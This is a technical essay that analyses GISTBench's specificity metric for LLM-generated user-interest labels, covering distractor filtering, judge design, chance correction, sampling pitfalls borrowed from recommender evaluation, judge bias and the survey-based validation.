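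The reference label limits how finely the test can distinguish between labels. If the tester used GISTBench's existing category "Basketball" as the reference, the filter would also remove the free-throw tutorial. "Basketball" would then score 100%, the same as the LeBron label, while "sports" would score 50%. More precise references would take more work, particularly because models cite different items, so each set of evidence needs its own description.

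Near-duplicates can be counted as correct instead of being removed. Yuan and colleagues defined a set of equivalent evidence for each fact and accepted any member of it. In an interest test, the set should contain only items equivalent to the cited evidence. If it contained everything that fits the label, "sports" would earn credit for tennis videos and the test would be circular again. Accepting more items also makes lucky guesses slightly more likely.

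Equivalence is harder to define for interests than for facts. Testers can check whether two passages give the same figure, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a Lakers highlights reel that features LeBron is equivalent to a LeBron reel. Even for facts, neither of the two small open models that Yuan and colleagues tried as annotators met the team's standard for reliability. One missed 42% of the valid support. The other missed only 13%, but 35% of what it accepted was wrong. Stronger models may do better.

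### Checking distractors before the test

Benchmark designers who write their own distractors can reject unsuitable ones before testing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) had to be especially careful in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* because their benchmark sometimes removes the correct answer. The model should then decline to answer, so if a distractor happened to be true, a model that chose it would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

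For each of 194 questions based on Arctic research papers, a language model writes four to six wrong answers by changing details such as a number, a location or the direction of an effect. A separate check keeps an answer only if specific evidence in the paper contradicts it under the conditions stated in the question. The check rejects answers that the paper simply doesn't mention, as well as any that a reasonable reading of the paper could support.

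The same point applies to interest labels. A video that a model didn't cite for "NBA Basketball Highlights" may still be about NBA basketball, particularly if it comes from a history the model never saw. But Wilcox and colleagues' requirement for contradicting evidence is hard to apply here, because a video about tennis doesn't contradict the claim that someone likes basketball. The tester instead has to decide how closely a distractor resembles the cited videos.

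*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find documents that help with a forecast, such as a document about an upcoming transit strike, among distractors that would mislead them. The distractors include documents about the wrong entity, variable or period. The team judged a sample of the output from each step of the process by hand, then adjusted the instructions for the model judges until the judges were at least as strict as people. The system rewrote anything that failed.

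A final audit found that all 6,975 distractors, an average of 25 per forecasting task, could be explicitly rejected. This perfect result is less surprising because the system had already replaced distractors that failed earlier checks. The audit shows that a large set of distractors can meet a written standard, but the standard must also be the right one. For example, a check that rejected every video fitting the label "sports" could also produce a perfect result, but it would make the specificity test useless for that label.

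For a test like GISTBench, which draws its distractors from existing data, examining the judge's mistakes would take less work than checking every distractor in advance. Annotators could compare each video in a sample of wrong picks with both the label and the cited evidence. If the video closely resembles the evidence, it is a false negative. If it fits the label but doesn't resemble the evidence, the label is too broad. If it doesn't fit the label, either the judge chose poorly or the model's own citations fit so badly that the judge passed them over. This check would miss distractors that the filter had wrongly removed, so the tester would also need to run it on some unfiltered pools.

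## The judge's task and the scoring of hits

Fostiropoulos and colleagues instruct GISTBench's specificity judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to act as "an expert in content analysis and user interest understanding". The judge receives the label, the 50 descriptions and the number of cited videos among them (n). It must pick exactly n videos that most likely led to the interest and return only their names, separated by commas. It doesn't see the user's history or the reasoning of the model that wrote the label.

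The answers average about 14 tokens, probably enough for three or four names but not for written reasoning. The team runs the judge at temperature 0, so it always chooses the most likely next token. Repeating a prompt should give the same answer, including the same mistakes. Each label gets only one mixed pool, so a different draw of distractors or a different order could change its score.

The judge must pick n videos, the same number that were cited, so a single score covers both wrong picks and missed videos. If h of its picks were cited, its recall (the share of cited videos that it picked) and its precision (the share of its picks that were cited) are both h/n. This holds only if the judge picks exactly n videos. The published formula counts hits and has no penalty for extra picks, so a tester should check that each list has n videos.

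The drawback is that the judge cannot answer "none of these". If a label fits nothing in the pool, the judge still has to name n videos, and the closest ones may well be the cited ones.

### Other ways to ask the question

A tester could instead let the judge choose any number of videos, ask it for a yes or no on each, or ask it to rank all 50. The table shows how the results would differ for the four LeBron James clips in the pool from the filtering example, where six of the 46 distractors are sports videos, including another user's LeBron reel. When the idealised judge has to name more videos than fit the label, it takes the closest matches. The false label is again "LeBron James interviews".

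| Task | "Sports" | "LeBron James highlights" | "LeBron James interviews" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name exactly four videos | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Choose any number, or answer yes or no for each video | 4 hits, 6 wrong picks | 4 hits, 1 wrong pick | No picks |
| Rank all 50 (chance that a cited clip outranks a distractor, with ties counted as half) | 93% | 99% | 99% |

When the judge must pick exactly four videos, the false label scores as well as the true one. Letting the judge pick any number exposes the false label immediately, and it also shows how broad "sports" is, because the judge picks ten videos instead of four. But the judge then has to decide how good a match must be, and two judges who understand the videos the same way could draw the line in different places. The tester also needs a second number alongside recall, since a judge could get perfect recall by choosing everything.

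Asking about one video at a time leaves the same problem of deciding what counts as a match, but the order of the list can't affect the result. It would take 50 prompts per label, which would raise GISTBench's 2.4 million retrieval prompts to about 120 million, although each would be much shorter.

A ranking contains the most information, because it shows whether a missed video came fifth or fiftieth. Counting the hits among the top four gives the same score as asking for four picks. Measures that use the whole ranking can be misleading, though. "Sports" gets 93% in the table mainly because the LeBron clips outrank 40 videos that have nothing to do with sports.

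There is good evidence that yes-or-no judges change their threshold for saying yes when they read something persuasive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The team changed only the explanation that came with each answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

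Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification attached, they rejected 29.7%, and with a step-by-step rationale 28.6%. They also rejected fewer of the right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without one. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the gains on right answers offset most of the losses on wrong ones.

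Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

- discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(R)
- decision criterion: c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

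A lower c means that the judge accepts more readily. If we put the average rates for plain justifications into these formulas, c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ rises only from about 0.54 to 0.61. The team's own calculation, done separately for each judge, gave similar results. The criterion shifted towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, and discriminability did not clearly change.

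Explanations made of generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question themselves first, helped only to a limited extent and inconsistently.

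Asking for exactly n picks largely avoids this problem. If a persuasive explanation makes every video seem a bit more acceptable, the order of the 50 videos stays the same, and so do the top four. GISTBench's groundedness check is more vulnerable because the judge assesses each cited item separately, so a more lenient judge would accept more evidence. The effect may be small, though, because the judge reads only a label of two to five words and no argument for it.

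A fixed number of picks doesn't help when the explanation points to particular items. For example, a longer explanation might read "This user likes NBA highlights, such as LeBron's game-winning dunk against the Celtics". The judge could find that clip by matching the words, however vague the rest of the explanation was.

The tester might get the benefits of both formats by asking the judge for exactly n picks and then asking whether each pick really fits the label. "LeBron James interviews" would still score 80%, but the judge would also answer "no" for four of the picks. This would add only a few words to each of the judge's answers.

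### Chance level and breadth

With n cited videos in a pool of N, the chance level is n/N. In a pool of 50, that is 10% for a label with five cited videos and 2% for a label with one. Random guessing often earns partial credit. When a label has five cited videos, five random picks include at least one of them 42% of the time, but all five only about once in 2.1 million attempts.

To compare pools with different chance levels, the tester can rescale the score S so that random picking gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

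corrected score = (S − n/N) / (1 − n/N)

In the NBA example, with three hits out of four in a pool of 50, the correction lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.73. In a pool of ten, it would lower the same score to 0.58. GISTBench reports uncorrected scores, which makes little difference because each of its pools has 50 videos.

The correction matters more for the caption tests with look-alike photos. Human captions scored 51.1% against two look-alikes and 39.6% against six, but the corrected scores are 27% and 30%, so the decline came from the lower chance of a lucky guess. The corrected score against 99 random photos is still 81%, so the similarity of the distractors has a much larger effect than guessing.

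The next step is to connect the score to how broad a label is. Assume that every cited video fits the label and that each distractor fits it with probability q, independently of the others. The number of distractors that fit, M, then follows a binomial distribution with N − n trials. As with look-alikes, a perfect judge has to guess among n + M videos, so its expected score is the average of n/(n + M) over all possible values of M:

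expected score = Σ C(N − n, m) · qᵐ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ᵐ · n/(n + m), summed over m from 0 to N − n

Here C(N − n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the distractors. For pools of 50, the formula gives these scores:

| Share of distractors that fit the label (q) | 1 cited video | 2 cited videos | 5 cited videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 74% | 87% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% | 55% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
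| 100% (chance level) | 2% | 4% | 10% |

The score of a label with five citations falls by 32 points when the share of fitting distractors rises from 2% to 10%, but by only another 37 when the share rises from 10% to 50%. The test is therefore good at distinguishing fairly narrow labels from fairly broad ones, but poor at separating broad labels from very broad ones.

It also separates the narrowest labels poorly. With five citations, a label that fits one distractor in 1,000 scores about 99% and one that fits five in 1,000 scores about 96%, because most pools of 50 contain nothing that fits either label apart from the cited videos.

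The differences between the columns are more worrying. Three labels that each fit 10% of the distractors score 20%, 33% and 55%, depending only on how many videos the model cited. Correcting for chance doesn't solve this, since the scores become 18%, 30% and 50%. If the extra citations fit, a model that usually cites five videos will seem more specific than one that cites two, even when their labels are equally broad. The tester could avoid this by putting the same number of cited videos in every pool, or by reporting a separate score for each number of citations from one to five.

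The formula can also give an estimate of q from an average score. A label with five citations and an average score of 75% would correspond to a q of about 4%, or roughly two fitting distractors out of 45. But loose citations and mistakes by the judge also lower the score, so when they are present, the label is probably narrower than the formula implies.

### Why scores from different pools can't be compared

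Researchers who evaluate recommender systems have argued for years about small random pools. In a typical test, they hide an item that a user chose and check whether the system ranks it near the top. Ranking it against a whole catalogue takes a lot of computing, so many researchers used perhaps 100 random items instead.

Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, showed that one recommender can score better than another on the full catalogue but worse on a sample, and that averaging over many samples doesn't fix this. A longer version, *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, adds that metrics become harder to tell apart as the sample gets smaller.

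Random items are too easy to beat. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, calculated that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when it is ranked against 100 random items instead. No user would scroll far enough to see that item in the full ranking.

Ranking the hidden item against a random sample instead of the full catalogue can reverse the order of two systems. In a made-up case with 10,000 items, system A ranks the hidden item first for half of its users and 5,000th for the rest, while system B always ranks it 150th. On the full catalogue, A puts the item in the top ten half of the time and B never does. Against 100 random items, A still succeeds half of the time, but B almost always succeeds because on average only one or two of the sampled items rank above the hidden one.

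The same reversal could occur with interest labels. Suppose one model always writes "basketball" for the LeBron clips, while another writes "LeBron James highlights" half of the time and "popular videos", which fits everything, the other half. With the random distractors from the earlier table of pools, "basketball" scores 80%, and the second model averages 54% because its labels score 100% and 8%. When all the distractors are basketball near misses, "basketball" falls to 8% and the second model stays at 54%. Both rankings are valid, because random distractors mostly test whether labels avoid being extremely vague, while near misses test whether they get the details right.

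Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) tried to repair the sampled tests in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* by estimating the full ranking from the sampled one. They point out that sampling has a "blind spot" at the top of the ranking. If an item comes first in a sample of 100 from a catalogue of 10,000, it is probably in the top 100, but the sample can't show whether it is in the top 50. For any item that comes first, they therefore keep doubling the sample until another item ranks above it or the sample reaches a set limit.

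This idea would suit specificity tests. When the judge finds every cited video, the tester could double the number of distractors and try again. Most of the additional computing would then go to narrow labels, which a pool of 50 can't separate. The tester would have to report the pool size at which each label first failed, because the raw scores would come from pools of different sizes.

Other evaluations have dropped sampling and rank every candidate. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) ranks every possible destination for models that predict the next connection in a changing network, such as which item a user will interact with next. Researchers can then no longer affect a comparison by choosing how to sample or how many items to include.

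The most recent evidence is less clear-cut. Krichene and Rendle treated the full ranking as correct, but ordinary user data are sparse and biased, and a sample could in principle cancel out some of the bias. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, therefore looked for a better reference. For films, they used 51 MovieLens users' ratings of their interest in a large set of recommended films. For short videos, they used the part of KuaiRec in which 1,411 users saw almost all of 3,327 videos. They then checked how well the usual tests reproduced the reference order of about 100 recommender configurations on each dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

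On films, the highest correlation was 0.43, from ranking the full catalogue and comparing it with the reference for lists of 100. It was 0.36 with 1,000 random candidates and 0.18 with 1,000 candidates weighted by popularity. For lists of ten, the popularity-weighted candidates did slightly better than the full catalogue, at 0.29 against 0.26. On KuaiRec, every design gave a negative correlation, so the usual tests tended to rank the better systems lower. This may be partly because the team had to treat viewing times as ratings for some of the models.

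Parajuli and colleagues mostly support the advice to avoid sampling, but they found no design that was best in every case. They also suggest that differences between recommenders may come as much from the evaluation design as from the quality of the systems.

Specificity tests don't yet have a reference of this kind. A tester could build a modest one by taking a few hundred labels, checking each against all 1,000 items in the source pool, and seeing whether the 50-item test ranks the labels the same way. Until then, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge and from pools with the same size, source, filter and number of cited items. GISTBench's scores for different datasets don't meet this standard, since random books may be easier or harder to tell apart than random videos. Its scores for different models on one dataset come closer to meeting it, but the models still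 differ in how many items they cite and in which distractors the filter removes.

### From hits to a model's score

GISTBench combines the hits for individual labels into one score per tested model. A language model first assigns each label to one of the 325 interest categories, and the benchmark adds up the hits within each category. It then averages the category scores for each user. The tested model's final score is the median of these averages over all users.

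The categories stop a model from earning extra credit by repeating itself. Fostiropoulos and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "LeBron James", "NBA Draft Picks" and "Lakers Trade Rumors" for one user. All three belong to Basketball, so together they count once in the user's average.

For each category, the formula divides the total number of hits by the total number of cited items in the pools. Only categories with at least one grounded interest enter the user's average. The following invented user shows how this works:

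| Category | Label | Passed the groundedness check | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | "NBA Basketball Highlights" | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Basketball | "Lakers Trade Rumors" | No | 1 of 5 |
| Gardening & Planting | "Balcony Tomato Growing" | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Stand Up & Roasting | "Stand-Up Crowd Work" | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Food Recipes & Cooking Tips | "Italian Cooking Recipes" | No | 2 of 4 |

The cooking category doesn't count toward the average because it has no grounded interest. Basketball scores 44% (4/9), gardening 100% and stand-up 40%, so the user's average is 61%.

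The paper is inconsistent about how to treat the Lakers label. The formula includes every label in a category, grounded or not, if at least one of them passed the check. But in the worked example with the NBA and Italian cooking labels, the paper states that the benchmark doesn't compute specificity for ungrounded interests. Under that rule, Basketball would score 3/4 and the user's average would rise from 61% to 72%. The worked example doesn't show which rule applies in practice, because its two labels belong to different categories and the cooking label is excluded under both rules.

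The description of the pipeline fits the formula better. The specificity test runs in parallel with the groundedness check, and the cost estimates include one retrieval prompt for every interest, not just the grounded ones. If the team used the formula, an ungrounded label can raise or lower the score of a grounded one in the same category. This would matter most for models that produce many ungrounded labels.

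Averaging by category also gives each citation more weight in categories with few citations. In the example, one more miss in gardening would lower the user's score by 17 points, because it would halve the score of a category with only two cited videos. One more miss in basketball would lower it by 4 points. A tester who corrects for chance should do so for each label before combining the scores, because the chance level depends on the number of citations.

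The median keeps a few unusual users from dominating the result, but it can hide a large group with poor labels. If 40% of users had a specificity of 10% and the rest had 80%, the median would be 80%. A user with no grounded interests counts as zero. A model that fails the groundedness check for more than half of its users would therefore get a specificity score of zero, even if its labels were very precise.

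Groundedness determines which categories count, so the thresholds for likes and watches also affect the specificity score. Fostiropoulos and colleagues rescored seven models with every threshold one step stricter, and again with every threshold one step looser. The specificity ranking stayed the same under the stricter thresholds but changed somewhat under the looser ones, where its rank correlation with the original was 0.82.

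### How reliable the judge is

All of these calculations depend on a judge whose accuracy the benchmark hasn't measured. The closest evidence comes from four annotators who looked at 1,000 item-interest pairs and judged whether the item supports the interest. Fostiropoulos and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the corrected score above, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.81 between any two annotators and averaged 0.86.

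This figure measures how well people agree with one another, though the paper takes it as support for using an automated judge. The study compares each annotator with the others and with the majority vote, but not with the Llama judge. The agreement does show that the question usually has a clear answer, which the test requires, but a model could still answer it differently from a person.

The annotators also had an easier task than the judge. They considered one item at a time, while the judge has to compare 50 descriptions and choose a fixed number. Most of their pairs were probably easy too, since the reported agreement figures imply that only about one in eight was a match. That is close to the proportion in a real pool, where at most five of the 50 items are cited, but agreement on mostly easy pairs is little evidence of how anyone would do with near misses.

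Agreement on single pairs can't stand in for accuracy on the full task, because small error rates can add up in a pool of 50. A judge that classifies 97% of single videos correctly, roughly the rate at which the annotators matched the majority, would wrongly accept one or two of 45 distractors on average. If it then guessed among all the videos it had accepted, a perfect label with five citations would score only about 80%. A judge that compares the videos and picks the best matches should do better.

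The missing comparison would be easy to make by running the judge on the same 1,000 pairs and measuring how often it agrees with the majority. A better check would be to give people a few hundred of the actual 50-item pools, with the same instructions, and compare their scores with the judge's. If people found noticeably more of the cited videos, the difference would show how many points the labels lose because of the judge.

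The team used only one judge model and acknowledges not testing others. Judges can differ a lot. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-VL-2B rejected 66.7%. But Qwen3-VL-2B also rejected 60.7% of the right answers, so it wasn't the better judge. Requiring a fixed number of picks would remove such differences in strictness, but not differences in the judges' knowledge or attention to the text.

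Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judges relevance and specificity, filters the distractors, and assigns the labels to categories, so a single misreading could affect the result more than once. For example, if it treated a British user's "football" as American football, it might reject the Premier League clips as irrelevant, leave other users' soccer clips in the distractor pool, and then fail to pick the cited clips.

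According to Fostiropoulos and colleagues, the judge is "distinct from all evaluated models, differing in architecture version or model family". That isn't quite right for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the eight open-weight models in the benchmark. DeepSeek's model card lists its base model as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is also GISTBench's judge. DeepSeek trained that model further on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, which made it a different model from the judge but with the same architecture and starting weights.

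This could help the distilled model's score. The distilled model and the judge may use words in similar ways, so a label that seems ambiguous to other readers is clear to the judge. The size of any advantage is unknown, and it could be close to zero for labels as simple as "NBA Basketball Highlights". The advantage matters most when comparing the distilled model with the original DeepSeek-R1, which has no such link to the judge.

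Rescoring the existing labels and pools with a judge from another family would show whether the distilled model loses more points than the others. It would also show how much the overall ranking depends on Llama. A few hundred users would probably be enough. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but it might also be better at guessing. If asked to find four videos for the label "entertainment", it could pick the four of the 50 that are about LeBron James because they share a topic. A control without the explanation would reveal this shortcut.

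## What the test found on user-interest profiles

Fostiropoulos and colleagues ran GISTBench on eight open-weight models and three proprietary ones: GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the synthetic data, specificity ranged from 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 31.8% for Qwen2-7B. The table gives the open-weight models' specificity on the four main datasets, with groundedness in brackets.

| Model | Synthetic | KuaiRec | Amazon Music | Goodreads |
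|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 (56.5) | 71.0 (44.1) | 74.1 (57.1) | 68.9 (43.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.0 (37.3) | 69.2 (42.9) | 75.0 (33.3) | 66.5 (33.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 (46.1) | 66.0 (45.8) | 73.3 (50.0) | 62.1 (40.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.0 (67.8) | 68.4 (56.3) | 70.6 (66.7) | 67.4 (58.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.4 (50.8) | 65.9 (55.2) | 70.8 (50.0) | 65.5 (48.5) |
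| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 (45.5) | 65.2 (43.3) | 60.0 (43.3) | 57.0 (42.1) |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.8 (14.2) | 22.0 (26.5) | 40.0 (28.6) | 0.0 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | too few readable answers | 0.0 (0.0) | 16.7 (5.6) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The groundedness score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of a model's interests that pass the groundedness check, averaged over categories. Recall measures the same passes against all the categories in which any tested model found a grounded interest.

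The largest gap is between the two smallest models and the rest. Qwen2-7B is 33 points below the next open-weight model on the synthetic data and 43 points below it on KuaiRec. The six larger models are within 14 points of each other on the synthetic data and within 6 on KuaiRec. Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest specificity of the six on every dataset.

The earlier formula converts these scores into estimates of breadth. With five cited videos and a perfect judge, a score of 83.6% means that about one of the 45 distractors also fits the label. A score of 65% means that about three fit, and 31.8% means that about eleven do. Qwen2-7B's labels may not be that broad, however, because a small model that miscopies item numbers would also lose points for citing the wrong videos.

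Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on KuaiRec and Goodreads because it had too few grounded interests to score higher, however precise its labels were.

The Amazon Music scores come from only 89 to 117 users per model, compared with 900 to 1,000 for the other datasets. About 87% of the people in that dataset wrote just one review, so a model can usually support at most one category per person. A person's score can take only a few values, such as 0%, 50% or 100% for two cited items, and the median can jump when a few people's scores change. Fostiropoulos and colleagues warn against using this dataset to rank models.

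Gaps of one or two points probably mean little on the larger datasets too. GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.0% on the synthetic data in the main results but 72.4% in a separate experiment with the same number of engagements per prompt.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version

The team argues that specificity and groundedness measure different abilities, partly by comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its distilled version. On the synthetic data, DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.0% on specificity and the distilled version scores 78.0%, but their groundedness scores are 56.5% and 37.3%. The team concludes that writing specific labels takes less scale and reasoning ability than counting the evidence correctly.

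This pattern is weaker on some other datasets. On KuaiRec, the two models are less than two points apart on both measures. On Goodreads, they differ by 2.4 points on specificity and 10.2 on groundedness.

The specificity score also leaves out many of the distilled model's failures, because a category with no grounded interests doesn't count toward it. The distilled model's precision on the synthetic data is 54.9%, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-R1, so its specificity score may come mainly from interests with clear labels and obvious evidence. A fairer comparison would use only the categories in which both models found a grounded interest for the same user. The team could do this without running more prompts, because it already tested every label.

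The two models differ in more than capacity, although the team describes the pair as isolating model capacity "within a single model lineage". The skill at writing specific labels could have come from the original Llama model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned for only two to three passes over 800,000 examples. Testing that Llama model would help settle this, though it couldn't fairly judge its own labels.

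The distilled model started from the judge's own weights, which could also have raised its score. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges often favour models trained on their output. The researchers trained two smaller models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B, then used the same three models as judges. Their bias score, which is zero if neither judge in a pair favours its own student, averaged 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but between −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. The low scores for that pair are mildly reassuring about Llama as a judge, although the experiment tested models trained on a judge's answers, not models that started from its weights.

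*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of circuits (small working parts of a neural network), explanations from the grader's own model family had no consistent advantage. For example, Gemini gave the GPT-written explanations an average of 0.58, while GPT gave them 0.48.

In both studies, the judges rated the quality of longer texts, where a preference for a familiar style could affect the ratings. GISTBench's judge is given only a short label and picks videos. But a hit still requires the judge to agree with the tested model about which videos match. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that agreement between related models is not automatically independent verification.

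The distilled model scores 13 points higher on specificity than Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size. The judge's bias toward a related model could explain part of that lead, but so could better labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from real differences in quality.

Only a large kinship effect would overturn the team's conclusion. If the effect added five points to the distilled model's specificity score, the model would actually trail DeepSeek-R1 by six points, still much less than the 19-point gap in groundedness.

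The table also contains better evidence from models with no direct link to the judge. On the synthetic data, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B have nearly equal specificity but differ by 22 points on groundedness. Qwen3-32B also scores 9 points higher on specificity than the larger Qwen2.5-72B, though their groundedness is nearly equal. This specificity gap shrinks to less than one point on KuaiRec, so it may depend on the data. Still, the two scores probably measure partly different things.

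### Longer histories

The team's other comparison varies how much of a user's history GPT-OSS-120B sees in each prompt. The results are for the synthetic data:

| Engagements per prompt | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 70.7% | 72.4% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Groundedness | 79.7% | 85.6% | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Interests named | 109 | 92 | 72 | 49 |

Groundedness is higher here than in the main results, probably because recall is measured against categories found by fewer models.

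Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that longer histories improve groundedness much more than specificity. They compare the 3.9-point gain in specificity with a 10.8-point gain in recall, and argue that the two metrics respond to different inputs. But both scores rose at every step, so the experiment shows that both respond to the same input, but by different amounts.

The gains from longer prompts are also hard to compare because the two scores have different spreads. On the synthetic data, the six stronger open-weight models span a range of 14 points on specificity and 31 on groundedness. Longer prompts raise specificity by 28% of its range and groundedness by 42% of its range. Specificity still improves less, but the difference is smaller than in raw points.

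The 3.9-point gain in specificity may come from extra citations rather than better labels. A model given more engagements can cite more videos for each interest, and extra citations can raise the score of an unchanged label by 20 points or more. A small increase in citations would therefore be enough to produce the gain.

The experiment also varies prompt length rather than history length. If the team used each synthetic user's whole history at every prompt length, going from 50 to 200 engagements per prompt cut the number of prompts per user from about 84 to 21.

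If the published counts are totals per user, the number of interests per prompt rose from 1.3 to 2.3. That would weaken the team's claim that the model became "more selective" because it named fewer interests. The model may have named fewer overall because it had fewer chances to repeat itself.

### The survey of 593 users

To check the metrics, the team surveyed 593 users of the video platform about their interests and compared their answers with each model's predictions. Survey precision is the share of predicted interests that the user reported, and survey recall is the share of reported interests that the model predicted. The table's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated from the published figures. The other columns give the GISTBench scores for the same users.

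| Model | Survey F1 | Specificity | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.3% | 84.8% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.1% | 83.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 87.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.0% | 80.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 53.6% | 83.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.6% | 76.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.1% | 46.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

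Fostiropoulos and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.67 between survey F1 and the benchmark's scores. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Each model's benchmark score is the geometric mean of its groundedness and specificity (the square root of their product). This mean ranks the eight models in the same order as groundedness alone, so the correlation provides no separate evidence about specificity.

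Specificity alone agrees with the survey better than the combined score does. The exact figures depend on the near-tie between Qwen3-VL-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on survey F1:

| Rank correlation with survey F1 | Qwen3-VL-235B first | DeepSeek-R1 first |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, all eight models | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Combined score, all eight models | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Specificity, without the two smallest models | 0.70 | 0.61 |
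| Combined score, without the two smallest models | −0.03 | 0.20 |

The team's figure of 0.67 matches the second column, perhaps because the team calculated survey F1 from unpublished scores for individual users. In either column, much of the agreement comes from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two lowest-ranked models on every measure. Llama's scores are especially weak evidence because they come from only 20 users. Most of its answers for the other users were too malformed to read.

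The correlations are imprecise because only eight models were tested. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.98 for specificity, and from slightly below zero to 0.93 for the combined score, whose reported correlation is 0.67. The data therefore don't establish that specificity tracks the survey better than the combined score does. Among the six stronger models, specificity has a correlation of 0.70 with the survey, and a random ranking would match the survey at least that well about 7% of the time. The models also aren't independent samples, since four of the eight are from the Qwen family.

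Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish that the metric measures specificity. The survey tests whether a model's predictions are true and complete, and more capable models may be better both at making such predictions and at writing narrow labels. The survey could also favor broad labels. A reported interest in basketball might match "sports" as easily as "NBA highlights", depending on how strictly the team matched the labels.

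A better check would be to have these users, or other people, rate how specific individual labels are, then compare each rating with the label's score. One model's output alone would provide thousands of labels to compare, instead of eight model averages.

Seven models' specificity rankings on synthetic users have a correlation of only 0.45 with their rankings on the survey's real users, or 0.12 without Qwen2-7B. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, is fourth among the open-weight models on the synthetic data but first on real users. The benchmark reliably separates weak models from capable ones, but its ranking of the capable ones doesn't carry over well to real users. The team cites the 0.67 correlation as evidence that combining several people's histories doesn't distort the model rankings, but both sides of that correlation come from the real users, so it doesn't test whether synthetic users are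 a good substitute.

### Computing cost and later use

Scoring the eight open-weight models took about 760 hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. The specificity test took 360 of those hours, just under half of the total, with 115 spent filtering the distractors and 245 picking out the cited videos. The groundedness check took 380 hours. At the team's rough price of $2 to $3 per hour, the specificity test cost $720 to $1,080, or around $90 to $135 per model. These figures exclude the cost of generating the interests.

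Scoring time depends more on how many interests a model names than on the model's size. The full scoring took 56 hours for DeepSeek-R1 and 137 hours for GPT-OSS-120B, which named more than twice as many interests.

The team found that 100 synthetic users give almost the same groundedness ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.99, using about 10% of the tokens. Specificity may need more users because the leading models' scores are closer together. The benchmark lacks a second judge, but one of similar size to the first could redo the retrieval step on 100 users for all eight models in roughly 25 hours, for $50 to $75.

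Little published work seems to have followed up on the specificity metric. The clearest case is CLEAR, the editable-interests system that Meta described in October 2026. The CLEAR paper shares nine of GISTBench's eleven authors and cites GISTBench as a way to check interests against a user's history, but it doesn't report a specificity score.

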